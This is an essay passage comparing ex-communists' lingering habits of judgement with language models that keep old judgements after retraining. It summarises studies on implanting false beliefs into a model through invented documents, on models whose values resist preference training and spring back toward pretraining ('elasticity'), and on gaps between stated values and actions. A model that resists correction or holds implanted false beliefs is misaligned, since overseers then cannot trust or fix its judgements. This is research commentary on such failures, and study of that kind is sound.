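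The survey also covered several hundred people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under communism. Those with at least one parent from East Germany were more likely to want the state to protect families and old people, though the evidence on old people was weaker. The other three areas showed no clear difference. Being born in the east had no detectable effect once the researchers took the parents' origin into account, while the parents' own answers predicted their children's. These young people had no habits left over from the old state, so they must have picked up the view at home or from someone close to the family. Anscombe and MacIntyre described the same kind of survival on a larger scale than one family.

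Teaching these judgements to children also complicates the results for the parents. A mother in Leipzig who teaches her daughter that the state should look after families may spend the next twenty years repeating that judgement and giving herself reasons for it.

### What former members say about themselves

Memoirs can describe reactions that the writer no longer endorses, which these surveys do not cover. In *The God That Failed* (1949), the best-known collection by former communists and sympathisers, the novelist Arthur Koestler recalls travelling through the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He learned to classify everything that shocked him as the heritage of the past and everything he liked as the seeds of the future, and he says that this sorting became automatic. His account illustrates how a habit of thought might form, but at the time the habit served a belief he still held.

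Ignazio Silone, who helped found the Italian Communist Party, wrote in the same book that the experience leaves a mark on a person's character for life. He thought former communists were as easy to recognise as former priests. But he also said his faith in socialism was stronger than ever, so some of what people recognised in him may have been a value he kept on purpose.

Isaac Deutscher, who had been expelled from the Polish Communist Party but remained a Marxist, was harsher when he reviewed the book in 1950. He described the typical ex-communist as an inverted Stalinist who still sees the world in black and white and has only swapped the colours. This is close to the idea that converts can change their verdicts but keep their way of judging. But Deutscher had a political quarrel with these writers, and he could not know whether the party had taught them to think in black and white or had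 attracted people who already did.

Former believers have left similar accounts. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian critic who had been ordained in the Church of England, wrote in 1865 that he now believed in nothing, but that he believed in morality no less and meant to live and die like a gentleman. Anscombe could have used him as an example of someone who kept the moral "ought" after he stopped believing in a divine lawgiver. But Stephen sounds entirely content to keep his morality without his faith. A better example of a cognitive shard would be someone who no longer believed in the Sabbath but still found himself condemning a neighbour for working on a Sunday, and was annoyed with himself for it.

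## Do language models keep old habits of judgement after their values or facts are changed?

Psychologists who study former believers can't choose who stops believing, and they usually have to rely on people's own accounts of what they used to think. Researchers can avoid both problems with language models by copying a model, training only one copy in an old way of judging, and then changing the same fact or value in both. A cognitive shard should therefore be easier to find in a language model than in a person, if models can have habits of thought.

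### Rewarding a line of reasoning

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of each token depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. During part of their training, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward if it is right. Training then makes everything the model wrote before a right answer more likely, including the reasoning, which the program does not check. This method is about as crude as Udell's suggestion that sugar reinforces whatever a baby has just been thinking.

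Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when such training should favour thinking. In the usual mathematical description, an agent in a situation s takes an action, which may earn a reward and change the situation. They add a *thought state*, τ, and *thought actions*, which change τ but earn nothing and leave the outside world as it was. For a language model, s is the question plus whatever it has written of its answer, τ is the reasoning so far, and a thought action adds to that reasoning. The value of a thought action is

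γ × v(s, τ′)

Here τ′ is the resulting thought state, and v(s, τ′) is the reward the agent can expect from there. Thinking delays the reward, and the discount factor γ makes a delayed reward worth slightly less. Training replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if the thought has the higher value.

Suppose a model judges workplace quarrels, and a grader gives a reward of 1 for each verdict it approves of. The model earns the reward 60 per cent of the time if it gives its verdict at once, and 80 per cent of the time if it first writes "Who holds the power here?" With a discount factor γ of 0.95, writing the question has a value of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, compared with 0.6 for an immediate verdict. Training therefore favours the question, and the model does not need to work out why it helps. If the grader's standards later change and the question leads to a reward only half the time, its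 value drops to 0.475, but the model will keep writing it unless more training removes the habit.

The best possible agent in this theory never thinks, because thinking takes time and an agent that already knows the best move gains nothing from it. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent on a line of ten positions. The agent always walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in a second. After one round of training, it switches to the second state before it moves. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal from nearby but still switches first when it is far away, and after ten rounds it never switches.

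Thinking can help only if the agent already has an ability for the thought to activate. In another simulation, an agent on a five-by-five grid learned by imitation to go to the bottom right corner after signal A and the top left corner after signal B. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded it for visiting both corners in that order. It learned to give itself signal A, walk to the first corner, give itself signal B and walk to the second. A copy that could not produce the signals learned much more slowly, and agents without the earlier training never learned the task. Similarly, asking "Who holds the power here?" would probably help a language model earn rewards only because it had already read many texts in which that question leads to a certain kind of verdict.

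Hanna and Corrado gave eleven language models, none of which they had trained, 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without the intermediate steps. The steps raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 5 to 96 per cent, and every other model improved too. But the prompt supplied correct partial sums, so the models had only one addition left to do. The experiment shows that extra text can make a reward more likely, which the theory requires, but not that a model keeps writing such text after it stops being useful.

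### Changing the reward model

When nobody can check an answer automatically, developers often use a separate reward model to score answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe a common procedure called PPO. Developers first train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They then adjust the language model to increase, on average,

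r(x, y) − β × KL

Here, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x. KL measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved since this stage of training began, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

After training, the language model answers without using the reward model. If the developers revise the reward model, or the written principles that guided the training, the language model stays the same until they train it again. Such a revision is like a change in the values of a child's parents, whereas a change in a person's own values can affect her next plan. Even when training resumes, the KL term pulls the model towards its old answers.

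### A devaluation test for a language model

A fair test therefore has to change something the model can use. Researchers could start by rewarding a model for asking, in every quarrel, who is stronger. They could then train it on the principle that disputes should be decided on their merits. To check that the training worked, they could see whether the model states this principle in several wordings and applies it in another task, such as drafting a grievance procedure. They could then give it pairs of quarrels that differ only in which party is the manager. If its verdicts depend on rank, the old way of judging may have survived.

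For comparison, a second model should receive the new principle without the earlier rewards. A preference for the weaker party might not come from the rewards, because models also learn from human writing that takes sides in disputes between managers and workers.

Language models are easier to test than rats in one respect. A model's weights do not change when it answers a question, so researchers don't have to withhold rewards to stop it learning during the test. But earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones, so each quarrel should be presented in a new conversation.

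Existing experiments cover parts of this test, but none of those described here varied the power or character of the people in a moral case.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of inserting false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. It used 24 claims, one at a time. Most conflicted with what the model had already learned, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The simplest method was to state the claim persuasively in the instructions that precede a conversation. The second edited the parts of the network associated with a particular fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

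They then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. A model that had only learned to repeat "450" might still have written 350 into the software.

The edited models mostly failed these tests. Editing often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others. This looks like a lag, but the edit may never have established the new fact well enough for a fair comparison. The models trained on documents used the new claim widely, except when it was absurd, and usually kept it under pressure, for example when another language model argued against it for four turns. The models that had only read the instructions also used the claim widely, but they often abandoned it under such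 pressure.

When training changed a fact thoroughly, the model's estimates and plans mostly changed with it. This counts against the idea that language models' judgements generally lag behind changes in their facts. An agent with cached values has to correct each score separately. In a neural network, many answers depend on the same weights, so changing one answer can change others that nobody trained.

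Old knowledge did survive in some places. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. Slocum and colleagues found that claims like this, which contradict basic knowledge about the world, were the hardest to make robust. By analogy, a newly trained moral principle might fail wherever it contradicts many other things the model has learned. But they tested only facts, and they list beliefs about what people ought to do as a topic for future research.

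Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the new claims. Slocum and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the claims and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. In the baking example, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a view it had reached early in its reasoning. If this also holds for moral judgements, an old question that comes up in the first few lines could decide the verdict, however long the model reasons.

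They also looked for traces of the old facts inside a smaller model. They trained it on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then searched its internal activity for a pattern that separated true statements from false. The pattern identified most of the false claims as false, but it missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from shortly before. The model may still have absorbed the claims that the pattern identified as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the pattern may have reflected that difference.

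### Old solutions to new puzzles

In the water-jar puzzles, people who have practised a long solution tend to keep using it when a short one would work. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked for a similar habit in language models. They changed 84 problems from two collections of competition mathematics and wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles, so that the familiar solution no longer worked or was far too complicated. In one of the classic puzzles, the solver has to work out how a rabbit population grows from a single breeding pair. In the changed version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the population stays the same. One reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth.

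A wrong answer alone would not show a habit, since the model might have overlooked the change. Jang and colleagues therefore used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt showed that the model had noticed the new condition. Their main score is the percentage of correct answers among the attempts that passed this check. Of the measures in these studies, this score comes closest to the criterion for a cognitive shard, because it counts only attempts in which the model had apparently noticed the change.

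The table gives this score for five pairs of models, with and without long written reasoning.

| Model | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with | Changed AIME problems, without | Changed AIME problems, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% | 46% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66% | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% | 59% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% | 58% | 57% |

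AIME is an American mathematics competition for schools. Most of these figures have margins of error of 3 to 8 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

The Qwen3 results are the most informative because users can switch long reasoning on and off in the same model, which keeps its stored knowledge constant. The model did worse with long reasoning on. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's account of people, more time to plan should make them more likely to act on new values. But if practice has shaped the planning itself, more planning could bring back the old answer. Jang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each paragraph of reasoning with solutions to the original and changed problems. When the final answer was wrong, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution tended to grow as the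 reasoning went on. Accuracy dropped sharply once that share passed about 40 per cent.

A model may also fail the rabbit puzzle because it takes the strange word for a mistake and answers the famous puzzle it thinks the person meant, which could be a reasonable response. Jang and colleagues found many attempts in which the model treated the change as a typing or translation error. To test this explanation, they told Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no such errors and that it had to follow the conditions as written. The most effective version of this hint raised its score on the changed AIME problems from 33 to 45 per cent. Assuming that the user made a mistake therefore probably explains part of the failure, but the score was still far below the 75 per cent that the model achieved on the original problems without a hint. Some of the remaining gap could be because the changed problems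 were harder.

Limiting the reasoning to 2,000 tokens helped more, raising the same model's score on the changed problems to 54 per cent, but its score on the originals fell from 75 to 31 per cent. The model needed the long reasoning for the original problems, though it caused mistakes on the changed ones. With the hint, the score on the originals did not fall but rose to 81 per cent, though that increase is within the margin of error.

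These puzzles still differ from the former activist's quarrels, because she has held her new view for some time and applies it everywhere, whereas the rabbits' infertility was a condition of a single question. Nobody had changed what the model had learned or checked whether it could use the new condition in another task.

### Training in new values

Bhatia and colleagues studied values more directly, by following small models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen3, through two stages of training. The first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a model to imitate example answers. The second, *preference optimisation*, uses PPO or a similar method to train it to favour some answers over others. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions across eleven topics, including whether a country should stop immigration. Another language model classified the answers as supporting,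 opposing or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 92 per cent of a sample.

The first stage quickly set most of the values. After training on WildChat, a collection of conversations with an earlier chatbot, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to be neutral. Neither collection was meant to teach values, but 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

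Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed little. But in their own figures, one method, SIMPO, raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced in support for immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style and seldom took opposite positions.

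To test this, they created 9,453 pairs of answers that did take opposite positions. One version of the training rewarded the supportive answer in each pair, and the other rewarded the opposing one. This comes close to reversing a reward model and checking whether the language model's answers change to match. With PPO, the smallest Llama model's support on immigration stayed the same when training rewarded support, and fell by only 2 points when training rewarded opposition.

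PPO causes this apparent stubbornness by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier answers. When Bhatia and colleagues reduced the penalty by lowering β, the model moved further. They also tried DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO raised support by 53 points when training rewarded support. When training rewarded opposition, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main position. DPO also ties the model to its earlier version, and Bhatia and colleagues argue that it has less effect when the preferred answer was unlikely to begin with.

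These models kept old judgements through training that rewarded the opposite. But the new value existed only in the training signal. Nobody showed that a model could state the new position and apply it elsewhere while still giving its old verdicts. A model that still supports immigration after this training may just have kept its old value, in whatever sense a model has values.

The pattern may extend beyond political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues say that a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues found the same thing for safety in general in Google's Gemini models. If this is right, developers who want to replace an old way of judging should start with the examples the model imitates, since changing the preferences afterwards may have little effect.

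### Springing back

Training can also succeed at first and then be undone by further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model trained on a huge collection of general text, and then on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, tends to return to what it learned from the general text when someone trains it further on something else. They call this tendency *elasticity*.

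They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older collection of text should worsen at a rate inversely proportional to that collection's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If there were 10,000 times as much general text as good examples, the model's fit to the good examples would worsen about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the general text.

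In the experiments, the models' performance dropped quickly with further training, then levelled off as the models approached their original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models trained on more text. The theory simplifies a great deal. In particular, it treats all the collections of training data as if the model learned them together, but developers normally use them one after another.

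The former activist slipped back when she returned to her old friends. According to this theory, a model could also slip back after training unrelated to its old judgements. But it would return to the mix of views in the general text it learned from, which includes those of revolutionaries, headmasters and many others. Unless one way of judging dominated that text, the model's verdicts should become more varied rather than return to any one creed.

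### Do reasons help?

A model might change more thoroughly if it learns reasons as well as answers, just as a person who understands why her old rule was wrong may find it easier to spot new cases. Slocum and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They described each false claim in several paragraphs, with background, supporting arguments and consequences, and based the invented documents on this description. Models trained on these documents applied the claims widely.

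However, the reasons may not have made the difference. In another comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the same description, and the claim spread less well than it did with varied documents. Both sets of texts were based on the same supporting arguments, so the advantage came mainly from variety. To test whether reasons help, researchers would need to compare equally varied documents with and without them.

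Varied training texts might help a model for the same reason that variety would help a person. If "decide on the merits" appears only in essays about justice, the model may learn to produce it only in such essays. If the principle also appears in meeting minutes, complaint letters and stories about siblings, more of the cues that used to trigger the old judgement will lead to the new one.

### Inconsistent without a past

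Language models, like people, often act against the values they profess. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values in situations from 12 countries and 11 areas of life. They also had each model choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. When asked about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it. The researchers illustrate this value with actions such as choosing the family's doctor and making sure everyone complies.

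GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall consistency score, 0.56 out of 1, although its answers and actions disagreed in only 15 per cent of cases. The score is an F1 score, which presumably ignores the many cases in which a model agreed with a value and acted on it, so it depends heavily on the values the model rejected.

A model that rejects social power and then chooses to exercise it resembles the former activist. But Shen and colleagues did not change any values, and as far as anyone knows, the model had no earlier value that could explain the choice. The two tasks also used different kinds of question, and a model may draw on different texts when it answers a question about an abstract value than when it chooses between two concrete actions.

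Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that we should expect language models to be consistent. In remarks to MIT Technology Review, reported in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he compares a model to a book that praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, and says it makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. Anthropic found that its model Claude uses one mechanism to state that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

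In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered it 1776, 1945 and 1865. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that marked 1945 as correct, and other parts of the network used this mark to choose the option. When they weakened the mark on 1945 and added it to one of the wrong dates, they could change which option the model picked.

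This matters for the middle step of a devaluation test, in which researchers confirm that the model has learned the change. A model might mark "Disputes should be decided on their merits" as correct in a quiz while the mechanism that writes its advice to a quarrelling office stays the same. The researchers might then call the old judgement in that advice a habit, although the new principle never reached the mechanism that produced it. They should therefore also check the principle in tasks that don't mention it, as Slocum and colleagues did with the oven software.

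### Eleven million quarrels

A competing habit replaced the former activist's old one after eleven corrections. A deployed language model's weights stay the same however many quarrels it judges, unless its developers train it again on those conversations. A user may persuade it that rank is irrelevant to a missed deadline, and it may then judge every later case in that conversation well. But the old habit will be as strong as before when the next user talks to it, unless the model has access to notes from earlier conversations.

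The lag between a change in a model's values and a change in its judgements is therefore better measured in training steps than in days. Bhatia and colleagues already record how much of a training run passes before a model's position on a topic comes close to its extreme. Researchers could record this separately for the principle a model states and for its verdicts on particular cases. If the stated principle changed after 10 per cent of the run and the verdicts only after 60 per cent, a developer who stopped training at 30 per cent would release a model that described its new values correctly but still judged by the old ones.
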